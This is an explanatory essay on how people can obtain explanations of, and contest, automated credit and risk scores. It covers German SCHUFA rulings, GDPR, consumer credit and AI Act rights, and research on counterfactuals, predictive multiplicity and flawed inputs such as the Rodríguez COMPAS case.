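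On 21 October 2026, the same court decided four cases in which people wanted more than that. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written judgments, numbered I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each person a letter with their stored data and a table of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave the date, name, value, probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data.

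The data types were broad. General data, for example, covered a person's date of birth, gender and number of addresses. Other types were past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, credit use, the length of the credit history and, in some cases, address data. Someone could learn from such a table that SCHUFA had rated their recent credit activity as a risk, but not what had caused that rating or how much weight it had compared with a clean payment record.

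The Higher Regional Court of Dresden ruled against SCHUFA in October 2025. The Federal Court set aside the parts of those rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden. Hesse (2026) concludes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA does not have to provide any further information for now.

News reports differed on who had won. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, wrote in the headline that the court had decided in favour of the data collectors, while Rijo wrote in his that SCHUFA had lost its trade secret defence. Both headlines are defensible, because SCHUFA won all four appeals but the court's reasons will make it harder for SCHUFA to refuse explanations in future.

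The court held that SCHUFA owes people a fuller explanation when its score was decisive for a company's choice to accept or refuse them as customers. SCHUFA must then give its rating for every type of data and the relative weight of those ratings. It can't refuse by arguing generally that the method is a business secret. Presumably it could still argue that a particular detail is secret, and a court would then have to weigh that claim as C-203/22 requires.

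The Dresden court now has to examine whether each score was decisive. The four people also have to rewrite the two parts of their requests that the Federal Court found too vague.

#### Who has to prove that the score was decisive

The obligation to explain does little for people who can't prove that the score decided their case. OLG Nürnberg (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg, placed the whole burden of proof on the person. It held that the credit bureau didn't have to help, because the bureau knows as little as the person does about how its customers make decisions. OLG München (2025), its counterpart in Munich, likewise held that a claim against automated scoring fails if the person doesn't set out a decision that rested decisively on the score.

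Both courts had a point about what credit bureaus know, but their rule requires the applicant to prove something that only the lender can see. The lender isn't a party to the case and may not want to help.

The Federal Court disagreed with many lower courts. According to Rijo, its judgments name six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. Hesse reports that the judgments strengthen consumers' position on evidence. How much easier it is now for consumers to prove their claims will be clearer once the Dresden court has decided the four cases again.

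The consumer federation vzbv proposed going further in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025), with a general presumption that scores are decisive and a requirement that companies that refuse someone name the score, who calculated it and what role it played. This would put the burden on those who have the records. A credit bureau could object that it would have to disprove something it can't see either, but its contracts could require customers to record how they used each score.

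An Austrian case shows how long it can take to sort out who did what (gesetzefinden.at, 2026). A man first emailed a company to ask for his data in April 2021, and in June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned the most recent judgment in the dispute. A refusal in that case could follow automatically from either a credit bureau's report or the seller's own internal score. An applicant who doesn't know which one led to the refusal can't tell which company to ask for an explanation.

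#### The score that no company used

The Federal Court also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, which SCHUFA calculated only for consumers themselves. If no company received the score, no company can have drawn strongly on it to make a decision.

This is logical, but it means that people may have no right to an explanation of the score they knew best. The problem should shrink with the new score, since consumers and companies both use it. But the new score doesn't help the four people in these cases, because their letters date from 2023 and the points SCHUFA published in 2026 belong to a different model.

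#### Types of data and single entries

LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court two levels below the Federal Court, had earlier set a stricter standard. It ruled on 29 April 2025 (case 31 O 593/24) that the explanation must cover which input data affected the score, in what way and with what weight. General information about the calculation was not enough, and the bureau's business secrets did not justify withholding the explanation. The court also held that people can be entitled to damages if automated processing without enough transparency or control leaves them feeling powerless.

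The two standards would produce different explanations. Suppose a woman's file shows three credit enquiries and one new credit card, and one of the enquiries is false. Under the Bayreuth ruling, she would learn how much each entry lowered her score, including the false enquiry. Under the Federal Court's ruling, she would learn how SCHUFA rated her credit activity as a whole and how much weight that rating carried relative to her other ratings. She could then see that her credit activity was the problem, but perhaps not whether the false enquiry made any difference.

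Lower courts will probably follow the Federal Court where the two conflict. A person may still be able to get the weight of a single entry despite its judgments, because C-203/22 requires an explanation the person can use to contest the result. Someone who disputes one entry needs to know how that entry affected the result.

### What changed on 20 November 2026

Section 37a, a new provision of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, has governed scoring since November 2026. The law that implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive introduced it. vzbv describes it as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring in Germany, with requirements for transparency and for the data that bureaus may use. People still have to enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

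Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026). The published table for the new score already contains more than that. This requirement could make a bigger difference for the mortgage score and the older industry scores, whose weights are not public. In June, however, vzbv was still asking whether the new rules would reliably cover all credit scores from outside companies.

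The factors that most influence scores in general may also not be the ones that mattered for Jonas, who lost no points for payment defaults. If a bureau disclosed only the factors that matter most across everyone it scores, he would learn nothing about his own result.

The vzbv also asked how people would find out whether scoring affected their chance of getting a loan or a phone contract. The Consumer Credit Directive partly answers this for loans. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

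The word "involves" means Jonas doesn't have to prove that the decision was fully automated or that the score was decisive. Many claims against SCHUFA failed on those points. He also deals with the lender, which knows its own cut-off and rules but may not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. Under a separate rule in the directive, though, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit database search must tell them the result, which database it was and what categories of data were taken into account.

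The directive doesn't cover every decision companies use scores for. It excludes loans secured by a mortgage, so it doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of a refusal based on SCHUFA's mortgage score. It also doesn't cover renting a flat, because that isn't a credit agreement. Buying on account can count as one. In the wording printed by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the exception for deferred payments applies to large online shops only if, among other things, customers have no more than 14 days after delivery to pay. If such a shop refuses to give a customer 30 days to pay, the customer may therefore be able to ask for an explanation, but may not be able to if the shop refuses 14 days.

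### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to people affected by a decision that an organisation based on the output of a high-risk AI system. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

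Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it would mainly help people whom Article 15 of the GDPR leaves out. For example, if a bank employee considered the score carefully before refusing a loan, the decision would not be solely automated, but it may still have been based on the score. The bank would then have to explain what role the score played.

It is less certain that the right would cover a score like SCHUFA's. Logistic regression is an old statistical method, and lawyers can argue about whether a table of twelve factors with fixed points is an "AI system". A bank's own neural network would much more clearly qualify.

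When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 would apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal wouldn't postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the rule that determines which systems are high-risk, and without that rule Article 86 has little to apply to. Anyone relying on the article should therefore check the version of the Act in force on the date of the decision.

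### What an applicant can get from each rule

A weight, a reason for one person's result and a ground for objecting to it are different things, and none of these rules reliably provides all three.

| Rule | Weights | Reasons for one result | Grounds to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), after C-203/22 | Only if the explanation needs them | Yes, for automated decisions | Only if the explanation reveals an error |
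| GDPR Article 22, after C-634/21 | No | No | Yes, if no exception allows the decision; otherwise often a right to contest it |
| Federal Court, October 2026 | For types of data, if the score was decisive | Partly | Only if the explanation reveals an error |
| Bayreuth, April 2025 | For each entry | Yes | Yes, including a possible claim for damages |
| Section 37a | The strongest influences | Only if the bureau reports them for the person's own score | Mostly through the GDPR |
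| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | No | Yes, from the lender | Yes, a right to a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only if the explanation reveals an error |

For his car loan, Jonas should probably start with the bank. He can ask it for an explanation and a review under the credit rules, and under the GDPR for a copy of his data, including the score it received. If the bank answers that he failed its cut-off of 750 but met every other requirement, he has good evidence that the score was decisive, which he needs for a claim against SCHUFA. If it answers that his income was too low, he doesn't need to ask SCHUFA and can check whether the bank has the right income.

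## Gathering evidence that can overturn a decision

A person who knows that a score decided their case can respond to a refusal in two ways. The first is recourse, in which they accept the refusal and change their circumstances. Rosa, the invented applicant who scored 310 when her lender required 350, got only 40 of the 120 points for credit enquiries. If her lender counts enquiries for twelve months, she could make none for a year and apply again. She would then get all 120 points, which would raise her total to 390 if nothing else changed.

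Suppose instead that some of the enquiries on her file belong to another customer. Without them she gets 80 points for enquiries and a total of 350, which is enough for the loan. If she proves the enquiries aren't hers, she successfully contests the refusal. She doesn't have to wait a year, because she already met the lender's standard on the day she applied.

An explanation such as "too many enquiries" helps with both, but to contest the decision, Rosa also has to see the individual enquiries and find the ones that aren't hers.

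### When a decision counts as wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues define the two ways a refusal like Rosa's could be wrong. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let a decision of 1 mean the lender accepts.

- The normatively correct decision is y. The lender wants to accept exactly those people who would repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is 1 if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the applicant's true values, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those values repays, and τ is the lender's threshold.
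- The actual decision is 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ stands for the values in the file, and p̂ is the model's estimate.

If the threshold is 80% and 85% of people with Rosa's true values repay, accepting her is epistemically correct even if she later loses her job and defaults. Refusing her would be an epistemic error, which must come from a wrong entry in her file, a poor estimate, or both.

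From these definitions the researchers derive four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Facts the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | This person's true values call for a different decision | Wrong inputs, or equally good models that disagree |
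| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for someone with similar values | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate is wrong for someone with similar values, perhaps without changing any decision | LIME |

At the top two levels, Rosa holds the lender to its own aims, so she doesn't have to persuade it to adopt new ones. This suits negotiation, which is how most of these disputes end, rather than court.

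### What a strange explanation proves

People may want to contest a decision because its explanation looks absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on old German credit records. The tree refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. According to LIME, asking for more money also helped. Most people would take this as proof that the refusal was a mistake.

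It isn't proof, even if asking for more money should never help an applicant. The table below adapts the researchers' counterexample. A single factor runs from 0 to 1, the true probability of repayment equals that factor, and the lender accepts anyone above 50%. The model's estimate rises too fast up to the middle of the scale and then falls.

| Factor | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
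|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Accept |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Accept | Accept |
| 0.65 | 65% | 70% | Accept | Accept |

An applicant with 0.20 could justifiably complain that the model accepts a very similar person with 0.26, but the mistake is accepting the other person. Near 0.60, the model lowers its estimate when it should raise it. LIME would show this error, but all the decisions there are correct.

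The proof is sound for these two methods, but a counterfactual can be more useful than the proof implies. If two nearly identical people should get the same decision and don't, at least one decision is wrong. A lender that defends the acceptance would therefore have to reverse the refusal.

The argument is weaker for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision about similar people. An applicant might compare those conditions with a rule such as "anyone with this much in savings should get the loan". Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a conflict again shows only an error somewhere among similar cases. But if the rule is correct and covers the applicant, her refusal is wrong. Their counterexample doesn't refute this, because the person in it isn't covered by the rule. Still, this exception does little to support the use of explanations,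 because the applicant can see that her refusal contradicts the rule without using Anchors.

The German example also doesn't show how often such absurdities occur. The researchers let the tree grow without limit, and it was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of applicants were good risks. They then picked the refused applicant who needed the smallest change.

### Counterfactuals as a reason to look again

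Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to reverse the decision, and for contestability they require only a serious possibility of error. By this standard, the applicant who should have asked for 38 Deutschmarks more has a good case for a review. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from this difference.

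Counterfactuals are most useful when someone suspects discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that used personality tests to filter applicants. To show that he lost an interview because of the test, he needed to know whether a better result would have got him one. He also had to show that his illness caused the result and was irrelevant to the work. When the factor is forbidden, as race is, the counterfactual "you would have had an interview if you were white" might be enough evidence by itself.

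This kind of evidence concerns the person's own decision, not a neighbour's. The proof above doesn't cover it because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude ethical grounds. An estimate can be accurate and still use a factor the law forbids.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a Black woman and also reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her as a white man. A complete check of two yes-or-no factors takes three counterfactuals, and a check of five takes 31. An organisation that chooses which ones to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones. It also can't pick a single counterfactual that both offers recourse and reveals discrimination, because recourse calls for factors people can change, and discrimination usually involves factors they can't.

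Huang and Grote also consider people whom a generally accurate model fits badly. In their invented example, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as likely to have chronic fatigue, but would have rated his risk as low if he ate meat. That makes sense for most vegans, who tend to get less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. This counterfactual shows him which part of the model's reasoning to challenge, provided he knows enough medicine to see the problem.

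Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, an applicant will notice only if the bank sends her a counterfactual about that ratio. Showing her the file would work better.

The paper proposes letting people choose their own counterfactuals, with help from case workers who know the law, the subject and the model. Organisations would have to limit the number of queries, since enough queries could reveal the model or other people's data. With a fully published scorecard such as SCHUFA's, anyone can already try as many changes as they like.

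### Reasons a person cannot use

Lists of important factors often give people little to act on. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose measuring this directly:

responsiveness = changes to one factor that lead to approval / all possible changes to that factor

Their example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so this factor has a responsiveness of 1. Her age has a responsiveness of 0, because she can't change it.

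The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to FICO's data on home-secured credit lines. Of the applicants the model refused, 41.0% could get approval by changing one factor, 36.8% needed to change several at once, and 22.2% had no way to get it. For 77.3% of refused applicants, changing any one of the four factors that SHAP ranked highest would not have led to approval. For LIME, the figure was 92.7%.

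These figures partly reflect the model rather than the explanations. For 59.0% of the refused applicants, no single change would have overturned the decision, so even a perfect list could not have included one. SHAP named a useful factor for 22.7% of applicants, a little over half of the 41.0% for whom one existed, and LIME did so for 7.3%. On other data, with the same kind of model, SHAP named no useful factor for 46.8% of refused applicants in a large set of consumer loans and for all refused applicants in the German data.

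Even a useful factor can mislead people who don't know how far to change it. One applicant in the study was using 99% of her available credit, and a more complex model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. Another earned $4,100 a month and could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. A reviewer who finds such a pattern should ask whether the model is faulty before giving applicants advice based on the pattern.

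Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who can do nothing to change the model's result, and alerting developers or regulators. This avoids false hope, but it would be a mistake where people also need the explanation to contest the decision. These people have the strongest reason to check whether a refusal is right, because they can't get a different result by acting differently.

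### Wrong inputs

Rosa should ask her lender for every value it used, with its source and date. For each enquiry, she needs the company's name and the date. If she doesn't recognise an enquiry, the company that made it can check which customer's application prompted it.

The reviewer then reruns the case with the corrected values, using the model and cut-off from the day of the decision and changing nothing else. If Rosa's total rises to 350, the lender should reverse the refusal. If only one enquiry was false and her points for enquiries rise from 40 to 60, her total is 330, so the refusal stands under the lender's own rules, though the lender must still correct the file.

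When Freiesleben and colleagues argue for reversing a decision, they assume that the model gives the right result for the corrected values. A lender can hardly dispute this, because it relies on the same model for everyone else. It might reply that the refusal was reasonable given the file it had, but whether to reverse the refusal depends on which decision Rosa's true values justified.

With published weights, Rosa can do this sum before she complains, but Glenn Rodríguez could not. Police arrested him at 16 for his part in an armed robbery that killed a man, and a New York court convicted him of murder. Washington Monthly's *code of silence* (2017) reports that the parole board refused to release him 26 years later, in July 2016. The board cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had not broken a prison rule in a decade.

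Rodríguez found the error on his form. Question 19 asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the evaluator had ticked "yes". Because COMPAS's weights are secret, he couldn't calculate how much this answer had raised his score.

Rodríguez compared forms with other prisoners instead. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was strong evidence that the question mattered, but it didn't prove what Rodríguez's score should have been. Without the formula, he couldn't know whether the answer had the same effect for everyone.

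In September, the official responsible for the assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change. But nobody issued a new score, and the prisoner returned to the board in January 2017 with the old one. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he could not explain the error's effect without knowing the weights. The board released him anyway, after looking at his record and his age at the time of the crime.

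With published weights, Rodríguez could have got an exact figure in minutes, and the board could have checked it. The weights would not have settled the right answer to question 19, which asks for an opinion. According to Washington Monthly, some prisoners who had been violent in the previous two years got a "no" on it. Publishing the weights also would not have made anyone correct the form.

### Equally good models that disagree

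Even when a person's file is correct, the result can depend on which model the developer happened to choose. The three invented scorecards fitted the same records about equally well, but they gave 60, 6 and 33 points to someone with a 20-year-old bank contract and a two-year-old credit card. If a lender required 30 points from these two factors, it would accept this person using two of the scorecards and refuse them using the other.

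Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that a random seed can determine some patients' predictions, even when the models perform equally well overall. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that loan applicants may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved them.

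One such model is weak evidence, however, because someone who searches long enough can often find a model that favours a particular person. It is better to build many models without looking at the case and count the decisions. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose this measure:

conflict ratio = number of models in the minority / number of all models

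The ratio is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. For a whole data set, the researchers report δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level.

A developer builds the models by finding the most accurate one, training many others with different settings and different random samples of the data, and keeping those that are nearly as accurate. Changing only the settings isn't enough. In artificial data where half the cases had purely random outcomes, 10,000 models trained on the same sample missed much of the conflict between models, while 200 models trained on varied samples came close to showing its true extent.

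A reviewer should ask how large an accuracy gap "nearly as accurate" allows. These experiments included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. A lender could reasonably object that a model that is right 68% of the time is worse than one that is right 78% of the time, so a conflict ratio based on such models would prove little.

#### How likely is it that the refusal was wrong?

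Suppose 70 of 100 comparable models refuse Rosa and 30 accept her. If accepting her is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusing her is correct, 30 are wrong. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This is Freiesleben and colleagues' main result on multiplicity, and it assumes that her file is correct.

The 30% result shows that the lender's method is unreliable for Rosa, which is a good reason to review her case but not enough by itself to reverse the decision. It isn't the probability that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her is correct, the 30 models that accept her are wrong, and her lender used one of the others.

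Agreement among the models doesn't prove that a decision is right either. If all 100 refuse Rosa, the minimum chance of error is zero, but they could all be wrong because they learned from the same flawed data.

#### How often models disagree

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 simple scorecards of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The scorecards usually agreed. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70% of these people, and two scorecards picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time.

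The scorecards' weights differed a great deal, so the scorecards didn't agree just because they were nearly identical. By the paper's formula, 78 models that are each wrong 30% of the time could agree as little as 57% of the time. The scorecards disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off.

Other tools may produce more disagreement. Singh and Castillo required every scorecard to treat groups similarly and never to lower the risk for an unfavourable fact, and they think this may have reduced disagreement between scorecards. Earlier studies of other data, including data on COMPAS, often found more disagreement. Even in Singh and Castillo's study, about three in ten people could have got a different result from at least one scorecard.

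For such cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the scorecards produces. They call this a built-in appeal because the person gets the result of a successful objection without having to object. The policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of people who did not reoffend, compared with an average of 43.0% for their single models fitted without the fairness search. But it missed 31.1% of people who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for those models. Among the 1,881 people, this means about 200 fewer were wrongly flagged and almost 80 more were missed.

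The policy also had the best balanced accuracy of the methods they compared, partly because their training data contained too few people who had stayed out of prison. They argue for it only in punitive decisions, where overestimating risk harms the person being scored. A lender that accepted every applicant whom at least one model accepts would bear the cost of the extra defaults itself.

#### Uncertainty about one person's risk

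Counting decisions can hide how far apart the estimates are. The models might put Rosa's score between 345 and 355, or between 200 and 500. Her decision is uncertain in both cases, but with the wider range, the developer knows very little about people like her.

Medical researchers express the uncertainty in a risk estimate as an interval. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented 54-year-old with a brain injury. A tool called CRASH puts this patient's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The risk is high anywhere in that range, but an interval from 8.1% to 89.1% would leave a doctor wondering whether to use the estimate at all.

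The interval depends heavily on how much data the developer had. Riley and colleagues simulated models built on data from 50 to 5,000 people. With small samples, estimates for the same person could fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Estimates are also less certain for people with unusual combinations of facts.

The patient groups the researchers consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member wondered how reliable a consultant's "70% chance of survival" had been, and whether knowing this would have changed the treatment. The same person accepted that some patients would rather not be told.

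A reviewer can check how much of the uncertainty in the interval lies on each side of the cut-off. If 60% lies below and 40% above, Riley and colleagues would consider getting more information before acting. Some doubt remains even when the interval is narrow, because someone whose risk is known to be exactly 59% may still recover.

### Facts the score ignored

The additional information may be something the model did not use. For example, SCHUFA's score did not reflect one man's 300,000 euros, but a bank that saw his account statements might still have good reason to lend to him.

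Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if taking them into account would change the decision. The person should ask which factors the model used, submit a relevant fact that isn't among them, and explain why it makes a difference. The reviewer has to check that the fact is true and that the model's factors don't already reflect it. If the lender has past customers with similar scores and savings, their default rate is the best guide to how much the fact matters. Often the lender won't have enough such customers, and someone will have to use judgement.

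A new fact should change the decision if it plausibly moves the person's risk across the threshold. The reviewer needs less evidence if the person is close to the cut-off or the model predicts poorly. A fact also helps if it undermines the reason a factor counts. For example, someone who lost points for a recent move could show that they moved for a better-paid job.

The researchers support this approach with a proof that a decision-maker who uses more facts, and uses them perfectly, makes no more wrong decisions on average. The proof counts both kinds of mistake equally, and it fails for many thresholds other than 50%. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 85 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The lender accepts all 100 and is wrong about 15 of them.

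A new fact then divides them into two groups of 50. In the first group 48 would repay, and in the second 37 would. The lender now refuses the second group, so it is wrong about 39 people, the 2 it approves who will default and the 37 it refuses who would have repaid. It is still better off, because an 80% threshold implies that a default costs as much as losing four good customers, and by that measure its losses fall from 60 to 2 × 4 + 37 = 45.

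A right to submit facts on appeal avoids some of this, because refused people will mostly submit facts that help them. For the same reason, the reviewer shouldn't assume those facts are complete.

### Objections to the aim or the cut-off

Some objections remain even when the file is correct, the models agree and nobody has overlooked a fact. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 5%, and an applicant has a risk of 6%. Of every 100 applicants with her risk, about 94 would repay. Explaining the model does not settle whether it is reasonable to refuse those 94 to avoid the 6 who would default, because that depends on how much harm each mistake does and who bears it.

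She can ask for the default rates on either side of the cut-off, the costs the lender assumed and the alternatives it considered. These show whether the lender followed its own reasoning, but she may still think the reasoning gives too little weight to people like her.

People can also dispute what counts as the predicted event. Because courts are slow, a former prisoner may return to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence. A tool that counted every return as reoffending would learn from mislabeled cases. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at Catalonia's justice department to write rules that exclude these cases.

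Other people object to a factor even though it predicts well. Cheon and colleagues give a made-up example in which the most accurate model refuses loans to everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. A 65-year-old could accept every number in the model and still argue that a lender shouldn't refuse people because of their age.

A caseworker usually has no power to change a cut-off or remove a factor. The reviewer should record an objection to either separately and send it to whoever sets the policy, or tell the person which regulator or court can hear it. Otherwise the organisation may respond to a complaint about its policy by confirming only that the score was calculated correctly.

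### What the record must contain

For someone to contest a decision on any of these grounds, the organisation has to keep more than the score and a list of reasons. The record should contain:

- every value it used, with the source and date
- the model, rules and cut-off in force that day, kept so that someone can rerun the case with corrected values
- the share of comparable models that gave the same decision, how the developer chose them, and an interval for the person's risk
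- any facts outside the score that staff considered, and what they made of them
- the event that the score predicts, and the reasons for the cut-off
- the name of someone with the power to change the decision, and the date by which they must reply

Rodríguez had an official's written agreement that his form was wrong, but no one had to replace the score before his next hearing.
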